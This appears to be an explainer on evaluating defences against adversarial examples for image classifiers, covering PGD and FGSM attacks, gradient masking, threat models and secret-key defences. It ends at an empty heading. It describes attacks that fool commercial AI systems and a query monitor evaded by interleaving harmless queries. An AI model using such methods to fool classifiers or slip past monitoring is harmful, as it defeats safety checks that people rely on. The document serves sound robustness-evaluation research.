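# Attack iterations and threat settings in the evaluation of adversarial defences

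## What an attack can and cannot show about a defence

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, the model is a classifier that assigns it one label from a fixed list, and the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks, and they have proposed many defences, which are changes to a model or its inputs meant to keep outputs correct under attack. Most did not hold up, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon found their evaluations to be incorrect or incomplete. Often the attack in the original test was too weak, which made the defence look far stronger than it was.

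AI models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using a standard attack on publicly available models, then gave the images to commercial systems whose internals they could not see, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make such systems misidentify people or miss explicit content, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the system and the task.

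### Norms and the perturbation budget

"Slight" needs a number. To a classifier, an image is a list of values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and evaluators use a norm to measure how far the altered list x′ lies from the original x. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual choices, with the caveat that none matches human perception perfectly. Two of them matter most here:

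- the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|;
- the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance open to the attacker, who may submit any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255 the attacker may move each value by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All the values may move at once. (Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 0.031.)

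An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of all the changes to an image. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker could change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 levels each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses these two budgets for CIFAR-10.

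Whatever the norm, ε must be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Otherwise, an output counted as a mistake may be correct. Carlini (2019) made this point in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, criticising a benchmark that used far larger budgets.

### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Ordinary accuracy takes one run of the model per test image. Robust accuracy asks for much more:

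robust accuracy = the share of test images x, with true label y, for which f(x′) = y for **every** x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x′) is the label that the model gives to x′. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so a single image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, which is too many to try. Random sampling helps little when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have roughly a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known.

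An attack searches for an altered image x′ that fools the model. If it finds one, this proves that the model can be fooled on that image, and anyone can confirm the result by running the model on x′. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it, and we can't tell which from the failed attack alone.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model still classifies 500 of 1,000 test images correctly under an attack. Its true robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and it could be zero. If a second attack breaks another 100 images, the bound falls to 40%. Further attacks can lower this bound but cannot raise it, however many images survive them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs one method that works, and a defender, who must show that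 none can.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a model's robustness, but Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their leaderboard because they are often well below the true value, especially for models not trained for certification. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds, and their usefulness depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence.

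### One step and many steps: FGSM and PGD

A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with true label y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while most attacks in this field keep θ fixed and adjust x to increase it.

A gradient-based attack needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each pixel value. A white-box attacker, who knows the model, its parameters and the defence, can compute this gradient directly. Gray-box and black-box attackers know less and may have to estimate it or use the gradient of another model instead.

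The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, as +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no permitted change could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why such small changes matter. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε.

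Real networks are not linear, and a direction that raises the loss at x may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it runs as follows:

x₀ = a random point within distance ε of x

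xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t iterations, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step carries it outside. Under L∞, projection clips each value to within ε of the original. In the earlier example of a red value of 120, with ε at 8 levels, the highest permitted value is 128. If α is 2, the random start is 117 and the gradient is positive each time, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so projection cuts it back to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Under L2, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

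PGD-20 means 20 such iterations. A restart is a fresh run on the same image from a new random x₀.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to build a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images as training proceeds and teaches the model the correct labels for the attacked versions. They then tested one such CIFAR-10 network, at an L∞ budget of 8 levels, with white-box attacks of increasing strength:

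| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same network. Someone who ran only FGSM would have reported an accuracy more than ten points too high, and 45.8% is itself an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. Whether 20 iterations are enough depends on whether the attack has converged, meaning that more iterations would no longer lower the accuracy.

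### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class t. The attacker replaces the true label with t and flips the sign, so that each step lowers the loss for the target:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, because the target label t is a wrong answer, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a teapot, and the classifier labels the altered photograph as a different breed of dog. The targeted attack has failed, yet the model is still wrong. A defence that has survived only targeted attacks has therefore passed the easier test, which supports a weaker claim of robustness.

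Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised this objection to a defence whose developers had tried to show robustness only to targeted attacks. In their tests on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the defence failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets reached the target 98.6% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%, while untargeted attacks reduced it to 0.1%. The two targeted figures do not add up to 100% because the model assigned some images to a class that was neither correct nor the attacker's target. A report on a targeted attack should state whether it gives the attack's success rate or the model's remaining accuracy.

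There are good reasons to run targeted attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that attack papers tend to use targeted attacks and defence papers untargeted ones, because each group of researchers then takes on the harder task. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues chose random targets because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may mean very little.

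Targeted attacks can also be better than untargeted ones at finding adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a variant of PGD against nine likely wrong classes in turn and counted an image as broken if any of the nine runs succeeded. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave lower accuracy than the untargeted version with five restarts. An evaluator who has the compute for both should run both and count any wrong output as a break.

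### Scoring several attacks together

Results from several attacks should be combined image by image, because a real attacker can use a different attack on each image. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten unaltered test images. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6, so accuracy is 60% under either attack alone. Between them, the attacks succeed on images 1 to 6, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

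An evaluation should score each image by the worst result for the defence that any attack achieved on it, then average over the images. In this example, taking the single best attack and averaging the two attacks would both give 60%. Averaging the attacks is the worse habit because adding a weak attack then makes the defence look better. Carlini found that the DEEPSEC benchmark ranked defences by such an average, and objected that it describes an attacker who picks a method at random, which no attacker would do.

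The effect of per-image scoring varies. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack, which counts an image as correctly classified only if it withstands all four. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the individual attacks left accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%. These average 47%, but the per-image score was 29.4%. That is 1.8 points below the accuracy left by the strongest single attack, and Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the per-image figure. They still recommend the per-image score. It requires no extra work once the attacks have run, and it lets a reader compare two defences that looked strong against different attacks.

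### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can make an attack fail either by removing the inputs that fool the model or by preventing the attack from finding them. Gradient masking does the second. It makes gradients useless to the attacker, but the inputs that fool the model still exist.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way had no robustness to PGD. Carlini and colleagues attribute this kind of success against FGSM to masking, because the gradient close to the original image may point in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

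The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the defence being tested. Carlini compares this to cryptography, where an analyst learns nothing about one cipher's strength from the exact weakness that breaks another. Carlini and colleagues therefore think tests with unadapted attacks have very limited value.

An evaluation described as adaptive can still be inadequate, though. By 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what the new one required.

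### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is the closest thing the field has to an agreed checklist. Some of its authors devised several of the attacks described above. The list sorts common errors into severe flaws that can invalidate a result, ordinary pitfalls, and problems that affect only some defences. Its items range from stating what the attacker knows to checking that a larger budget never lowers the attack success rate. The authors included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which that check would have exposed the fault.

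In "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", Carlini and colleagues say the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Useless defences that satisfy every item probably exist, and some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues ask readers not to use the list mechanically, either to run an evaluation or to decide whether one is good enough.

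Later work supports the warning. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a shorter list in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. It consists of five symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had described and that other researchers had begun to treat as a pass-or-fail test. They tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the five symptoms. At a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence. This counterexample shows that passing the test does not prove a defence works, but it cannot show how often the test misleads.

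Researchers disagree somewhat about what should follow from this. Croce and Hein blame the lack of a procedure that works without tuning, and offer AutoAttack as one. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test, so the two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem.

The RobustBench leaderboard runs AutoAttack on every entry and also invites adaptive attacks. One model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%, but the black-box component had been much more effective than the white-box ones, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues reran that component with 30 restarts instead of AutoAttack's one, and accuracy dropped to 7.4%.

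## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box

Every robust accuracy figure assumes a particular attacker. If that attacker learns more, the figure can fall by tens of points, even with the same model, images and perturbation budget. Evaluators call their assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. Most papers compress the knowledge part into one of three labels:

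- a white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence;
- a black-box attacker does not see the model's internals, and works through queries or through a substitute model;
- a gray-box attacker knows part of the system.

These labels are too imprecise for judging a test. Carlini and colleagues point out that black-box attackers can differ in how many queries they may send, whether they see the model's probabilities or only its chosen class, and whether they have the training data. The term gray-box is even less precise, because researchers use it for attackers who know different parts of the system.

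### Stating the attacker's knowledge item by item

Athalye and colleagues found the vocabulary so overloaded that they listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret instead of redefining it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) later divided several of these items into levels in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers. The following table draws on both lists.

| Item | What the attacker may have |
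|---|---|
| Architecture | The exact design, a set of possible designs, or nothing |
| Parameters | All, some or none of the trained weights |
| Training data | The training set, other samples from the same source, or unrelated data |
| Training procedure | The full procedure, or single facts such as the loss function |
| Defence method | The method and its settings, the method alone, a set of possible defences, or no idea that a defence exists |
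| Random values or secret key | The values themselves, only the way the defender draws them, or neither |
| Outputs seen | A score for every class, the top label only, or nothing, with any limit on queries |

An evaluation should answer the question in every row. Athalye and colleagues think that for a threat model to be compelling, the attacker must at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

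Evaluators can easily overlook the last two rows. Some defences make random choices each time they process an image. In Athalye and colleagues' white-box tests, the attacker knew how a defence drew its random values but not which values it would draw.

The outputs an attacker sees matter just as much when comparing attacks. *SoK* (Suya and Hong, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, sorts them by how detailed the model's feedback is, whether the attacker can query the model interactively, and the amount and quality of the attacker's other data. Suya and Hong also added substitute models to a baseline attack that had looked weak, and the improved baseline overturned the claims of the paper that had reported beating it.

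The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, along with goals, objectives and capabilities. An older survey, *Wild Patterns* (2017), describes a fully informed attacker as having the training data, the feature space, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. That list has no separate entry for the defence, which is the item researchers argue about most.

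Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compare attackers formally, by representing each piece of knowledge as an oracle, a source the attacker can consult. One oracle ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second one's answers from the first one's. Parameters rank above scores because an attacker who has the parameters can run the model to get its scores. Scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score. An attacker can't efficiently compute parameters from scores, or scores from labels.

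Attackers can't always be ranked by how much they know. Knowing a model's architecture alone doesn't reveal its scores, for example, or vice versa. Papers use "gray-box" both for attackers who know the weights but not the defence and for attackers who know the defence but not the weights, so a good result against one kind doesn't replace a test against the other.

The survey also suggests that hiding the weights of an undefended model gives little protection. One attack on ImageNet classifiers succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the attacker had the parameters and training data. A version of the attack that used only a set of possible architectures, the training data and the training procedure still succeeded 93.5% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found no comparable figures for defended models. None of the 83 recent attack papers they gathered used any information about a defence.

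### What papers mean by gray-box

*Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tests a defence that redraws each image before classification, using one of three published definitions of gray-box. The definition comes from *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defence. Under the other two definitions, which Li and colleagues attribute to Taran and colleagues and to Zheng and Hong, the attacker does not have the parameters. Li and colleagues therefore call their own setting a strong one. Access to the parameters does make their attacker stronger, but unlike Zheng and Hong's attacker, it does not know the defence strategy.

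Other papers add further meanings of gray-box. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) uses the same definition as Guo and colleagues, then describes a variant in which the attacker knows the defence but not the network. *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses* (Sharma, 2021) has two gray-box attackers, one with the training data and one with the architecture. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) counts anything between white-box and black-box as gray-box. In *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (Hu, Nalisnick and Welling, 2022), a gray-box attacker always lacks the secret key, and the setting is dark, medium or light gray depending on whether the attacker has none, some or all of the parameters.

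| The gray-box attacker knows | But does not know | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | The defence | Guo and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Sivamani |
| Architecture, data and output labels | Parameters or defence | Taran and colleagues, according to Li and colleagues |
| Architecture and defence method | Parameters of either | Zheng and Hong, according to Li and colleagues |
| The defence | Architecture or parameters | Sivamani, as a variant |
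| Training data | Architecture | Sharma |
| Architecture | Parameters | Sharma, as a second case |
| The defence method, and none, some or all of the parameters | The secret key | Hu and colleagues |
| Anything between white-box and black-box | Varies | AprilPyone and Kiya |

The same experiment can also go by different names. An attacker may train a copy of the defended network, using the same architecture, data and procedure but a different random seed, and make the altered images on the copy. Mądry and colleagues called this a black-box attack. Hu and colleagues call it dark gray-box, and note the difference in a footnote. When Fenaux and Kerschbaum classified Mądry and colleagues' experiment, they listed its "black-box" attacker as having the architecture, the model's scores, the training data, the original training procedure and full awareness of the defence, and lacking only the weights.

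Researchers also disagree about what to call an attack by someone who has the weights and the defence algorithm but not the secret key. AprilPyone and Kiya call it white-box, and Hu and colleagues call it light gray-box.

"Zero-knowledge" is also ambiguous. *Wild Patterns* uses it for an attacker who can only query the system, while Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, regardless of how much the attacker knows about the model.

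Even a precise description of what the attacker knows is not enough to judge how hard a test was. Sharma attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was about 85% accurate on unaltered images. PGD cut this to 26.6% with the classifier's own gradients, but only to 73.7% with gradients from networks that had the same architecture and different starting weights. When Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of transfer attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, hidden weights gave little protection, and PGD-20 cut accuracy from 95.3% to 7.1%.

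The budgets may explain much of this gap. Hu and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Sharma's was 0.03, but it appears to apply to images rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, it would be at most 0.015, or less than 4 levels out of 255.

### One defence, several attackers

Guo and colleagues tested one family of defences against attackers with different knowledge. These defences transform each image before passing it to the classifier. If h is the classifier and g the transformation, the system outputs h(g(x)) instead of h(x) for an image x.

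They tried five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The other two were more elaborate:

- total variance minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest;
- image quilting rebuilds the picture out of small patches from a database of one million patches, all taken from unaltered photographs.

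Both are hard to differentiate, and both can involve random choices. Guo and colleagues expected these properties to make them difficult to attack.

The four attacks were FGSM, a ten-step version of it, DeepFool and CW-L2. The size of a change is its normalised L2 distance, ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, averaged over the images. A value of 0.06 means that the change is on average 6% as long as the image, when both are treated as vectors of pixel values.

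According to the abstract, the best defence eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. The two figures come from different experiments.

In the first gray-box experiment, the attacker used the defender's network, a standard ResNet-50, to make altered images, but did not know that the defender would transform the images before classifying them. Without a transformation, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops gave the correct label for 40–60% of the altered images, and total variance minimisation and quilting did so for 30–40%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 76%.

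For their first black-box experiment, Guo and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks on transformed images. They tested these networks on the altered images from the previous experiment, which the attacker had made for a network the defender had since replaced. They reported that quilting withstood 80–90% of these static attacks, even when the changes approached a normalised distance of 0.08.

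They then combined defences and also tested the altered images on other architectures. The best combination used cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting with an Inception-v4 network, and was 75.1% accurate on unaltered images and between 70.4% and 71.5% accurate under the four attacks. The attacker had again made every altered image for a ResNet-50.

Later gray-box tests gave the attacker the retrained networks, though still not the transformation applied at test time. For quilting with a ResNet-50, the published results allow a direct comparison at a normalised distance of 0.06:

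| Attack | Accuracy when the attacker used the original network ("black-box") | Accuracy when the attacker used the retrained network ("gray-box") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| Ten-step FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| CW-L2 | 64.1% | 30.5% |

Accuracy fell by 26 to 34 points when the attacker had access to the right weights, even though the attacker still did not know that the system quilted its inputs.

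When discussing their tests on retrained networks, Guo and colleagues describe cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting as "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting", but these tests were gray-box by their own definition. This slip could lead readers to believe that the defences are fairly robust to white-box attacks, which Guo and colleagues had not tested.

The same problem affects their comparison with ensemble adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on altered images made for several other models. Under DeepFool, accuracy was 1.8% with that defence and 51.5% with the combined transformations, but the attacker had access to all of the adversarially trained system and only part of the other one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their defences, but add that their defences are also at a disadvantage because they assume no prior knowledge of the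 attack. Ensemble adversarial training did better against FGSM, which it had used in training, with 69.2% accuracy compared with 49.5% for the best single transformation.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked with knowledge of the transformations. They replaced the steps that have no usable gradient with approximations and averaged over the random choices. At a normalised distance of 0.01, a sixth of the value in the table above, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% and the attack produced the chosen target class every time. Guo and colleagues had reported more than 60% accuracy for their strongest defences at that distance, and Athalye and colleagues had reproduced this result on a different network before their attack.

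(They also state the budget as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, but give it as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in their table of results. Only the smaller figure can be right. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square change cannot exceed the normalised distance of 0.01.)

The original gray-box measurements remain valid as measurements, but the later result from Athalye and colleagues disproves Guo and colleagues' argument that such an attack would be difficult even for someone who knew both the classifier and the transformation. Someone could object that Athalye and colleagues changed the threat model, but Guo and colleagues had set out to build defences that remain effective when the attacker has information about them. Quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process, according to a footnote by Athalye and colleagues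 based on correspondence with Guo and colleagues.

### Should the attacker know about the defence?

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how their system works. Kerckhoffs' principle, from an 1883 treatise on military cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy has this knowledge. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial defences and conclude that it is unreasonable to treat the defence algorithm as secret, even in a black-box threat model.

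The 2019 checklist finds no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, known as the zero-knowledge setting. It calls withstanding such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum", which does not suggest that the defence will withstand anything else. Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in a 2017 paper only to show that some defences failed even then. The checklist records their regret at not making this explicit, and asks researchers not to cite the paper in support of the zero-knowledge setting. Sivamani cites a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner as the source of four threat models, and tests a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it.

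Guo and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle. They criticise defences that depend on a particular kind of attack, since an attacker can switch to another. An attacker can also learn that a system transforms its inputs, but Guo and colleagues left attacks designed for that case to future work.

Researchers who prefer to assume a less informed attacker usually give practical reasons. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, propose a detector that plugs into an existing network, and test it mainly against attackers who know the network but not that the detector exists. They argue that confidentiality and product packaging make it hard to learn everything about a commercial system. This may well be true, but it supports a weaker assumption than theirs, because an attacker who can't obtain a detector's details can still suspect that there is one.

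In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) accept that researchers should probably always assume attackers suspect some form of detection. But they object that researchers let attackers skip the work of gathering information about a system, while requiring defences to be nearly perfect in isolation. A deployed model is one component among many, and an attacker has to get past the others too.

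Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, has full access to the detection model and knows some or all of the access logs. In the partial case, the attacker knows about 30% of a week's log, or roughly 24,700 requests. They calculate that a physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests in that week. Someone with the access the attack requires would probably work in IT and could bypass the detector.

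They also review four documented cases, including tests by security researchers:

- a server misconfiguration exposed source code and credentials at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, through which an attacker could have downloaded model information (white-box);
- the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's outputs to email headers, and researchers used them to train a substitute (gray-box);
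- Kaspersky's own researchers trained a substitute for its malware detector from the detector's yes-or-no answers (gray-box);
- fraudsters fed synthetic faces to a Chinese facial recognition system through a phone that bypassed the camera (black-box).

Each attacker in these cases needed a leak or a way to test inputs freely, which supports the point about gathering information. The cases are also a reason not to count on secrecy, because Clearview AI and Proofpoint ran commercial systems and both exposed information that an academic threat model might have assumed was hidden.

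Eykholt and colleagues put a monitor in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to show what a wider system can add. The monitor compared each query with the last 50 and raised an alert if two were suspiciously similar. PGD eventually found an adversarial example in all 100 trials without the monitor, but succeeded before detection in only 7 with it. The attacker then inserted harmless queries between attack steps to avoid detection. With 35 rounds of these queries between steps, successes rose to 25, and with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded.

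An attacker who knows the monitor's memory can therefore evade it by making extra queries. Eykholt and colleagues concede this, but value the monitor because it slows attackers down and makes them use more resources. The monitor also offers no protection against someone running a stolen copy of the model, because the suspicious queries never reach the real system.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Carlini and colleagues agree that a test should suit its purpose, and that evaluating a spam filter whose model attackers cannot access will differ greatly from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. When evaluating a deployed system, it is reasonable to withhold the weights and to test the monitoring and query limits along with the model. The case for withholding the defence method is much weaker. It relies on the hope that attackers won't discover the method, and the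 break of the input transformations shows how much a defence's success can depend on their not knowing it.

### Secrets that a defence may keep

Kerckhoffs' principle allows for some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask a defender to justify each one, and say that it should generally meet two conditions:

- it is easily replaceable, so that if it leaks, the defender can efficiently generate a new one;
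- it is not extractable, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

A defence can keep random values secret if it draws them afresh for each input and the attacker knows how it draws them. A single random vector added to every output of a network is not an acceptable secret, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the output received.

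A defence can fail even when its assumption meets both conditions and is therefore legitimate. Total variance minimisation, for example, failed even though it makes new random choices each time.

Secret-key defences try to protect image classifiers as cryptography protects messages, by relying on a key hidden from the attacker. Hu and colleagues use a key to shuffle an image's pixels, pass the shuffled image through a denoising network, undo the shuffle and classify the result. Against an attacker without the key or the parameters, the system was 77.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, compared with 62.4% for the same design without encryption and 70.2% for an adversarially trained network.

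For a 32-pixel-wide image, the key is a list of divisors of 32 that add up to 32, such as (2, 16, 8, 4, 1, 1). The defender can pick a new key instantly but must train a new denoiser for it, because each denoiser learns from images shuffled with one key. The classifier doesn't need to change. Whether the key counts as easy to replace depends on how quickly the defender could retrain the denoiser after a leak.

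Key extraction is the bigger concern. Hu and colleagues chose a denoiser that does not unshuffle the image itself. If it did, they explain, an attacker could feed it a picture with a single bright column and read the key from where the pixels ended up. They used four kinds of gradient in their tests but did not try to recover the key. Images of this size have about 47 million possible keys, which is very few by the standards of cryptography. An attacker with the denoiser's weights could try them one at a time on an unaltered image and look for a clean result. This search would be infeasible for larger images, since an image 256 pixels wide has around 10 to the power of 63 keys.

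The attacker may not need the key. When the denoiser's weights were public and the system shuffled each image only once, an attack that guessed a new random key at every step was especially effective. Shuffling each image twice largely stopped this attack but slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

AprilPyone and Kiya report much higher figures. They divide images into blocks and scramble each block with a secret key, in training and in use. Their best CIFAR-10 model was 92.3% accurate on unaltered images and 91.5% under PGD at 8/255. They cite the two conditions, and maintain that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model and that nobody can extract it from the model or the training data.

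Changing a key by retraining the whole model is slow, particularly for ImageNet, but the threat model is a larger problem. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. In their black-box tests, the attacker queries the protected model using a guessed key. But the second condition concerns an attacker who can query the real system, as any user of a public image classifier can. They also tested attacks that try to estimate the key. Even so, the 91.5% applies to an attacker with less access than an ordinary customer might have, and it should not be compared with a white-box figure for adversarial training, although the paper also labels it white-box.

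### What each setting can support

A white-box test can support the broadest claim. A white-box attacker can submit any altered image that a less informed attacker could, so robustness in the white-box setting implies robustness in the black-box setting. Carlini and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold. However, a defence that passes a white-box test may still fail a black-box one, because gradient masking can make the white-box attack fail without making the model robust.

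A black-box test supports a claim about a system whose weights remain private. The claim applies only to attackers who see the same outputs, have the same data and can make the same number of queries as the one in the test, and it no longer holds if the model leaks. Evaluators should still assume that the attacker knows the defence method.

If a defence relies on a key, its claimed robustness depends on the key staying secret. The evaluator should try to recover the key through queries, and should also report accuracy against an attacker who has it, so that users know how much accuracy they would lose if the key leaked. Hu and colleagues partially tested this by giving the attacker and defender the same key but different network weights, and the defence became much less accurate under attack.

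If a defence withstands an attacker who does not know about it, that is almost no evidence of robustness. A failure in the same test is far more informative, because an attacker who knows more can always repeat the attack. Athalye and colleagues ran this test on a detector that identifies altered images by their distance from neighbouring data. They made images that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence. They did not take the detector into account when making these images, and it still could not detect them.

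They also recommend that claims state the accuracy together with the norm, the budget and the attacker's access. Stated this way, the gray-box result for quilting would be that a ResNet-50 trained on quilted images keeps 31–40% accuracy under four named attacks at a normalised L2 distance of 0.06, when the attacker has the network's weights but does not know that the system quilts its inputs.

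## How many iterations are enough

An attack has run for enough iterations when adding more no longer lowers the model's accuracy. No fixed number is enough for every test, so evaluators have to check this for each model, perturbation budget and step size. Stopping too early makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Crossing the permitted region

A short calculation can show that some attacks have too few iterations to use their full budget. Under an L∞ budget ε, each iteration of PGD moves a pixel value by at most the step size α, so T iterations move it by at most T × α. If T × α is less than ε, an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the edge of the permitted region. For example, if a paper reports a budget of 8/255 but runs ten steps of 0.5/255, its attack can change each value by at most 5/255.

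PGD usually starts from a random point instead. Some values then begin close to the edge they need to reach, but others begin near the opposite edge and have to move almost 2ε. With a budget of 8 levels and ten steps of half a level, only about 31% of values would start close enough to reach the edge, even if the gradient pointed the same way throughout. Evaluators should therefore aim for T × α of at least 2ε, which takes 32 iterations at half a level per step. The same rule works for an L2 budget, where α is the length of each step, because no two permitted images are more than 2ε apart.

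An attack that meets this requirement may still be too short. The gradient can change sign as the image changes, so pixel values move back and forth and end up changing by less than T × α. Carlini and colleagues say that the number of iterations needed is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size, and often depends on the dataset's complexity. Doubling ε or halving α should therefore require about twice as many iterations.

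### Finding the plateau

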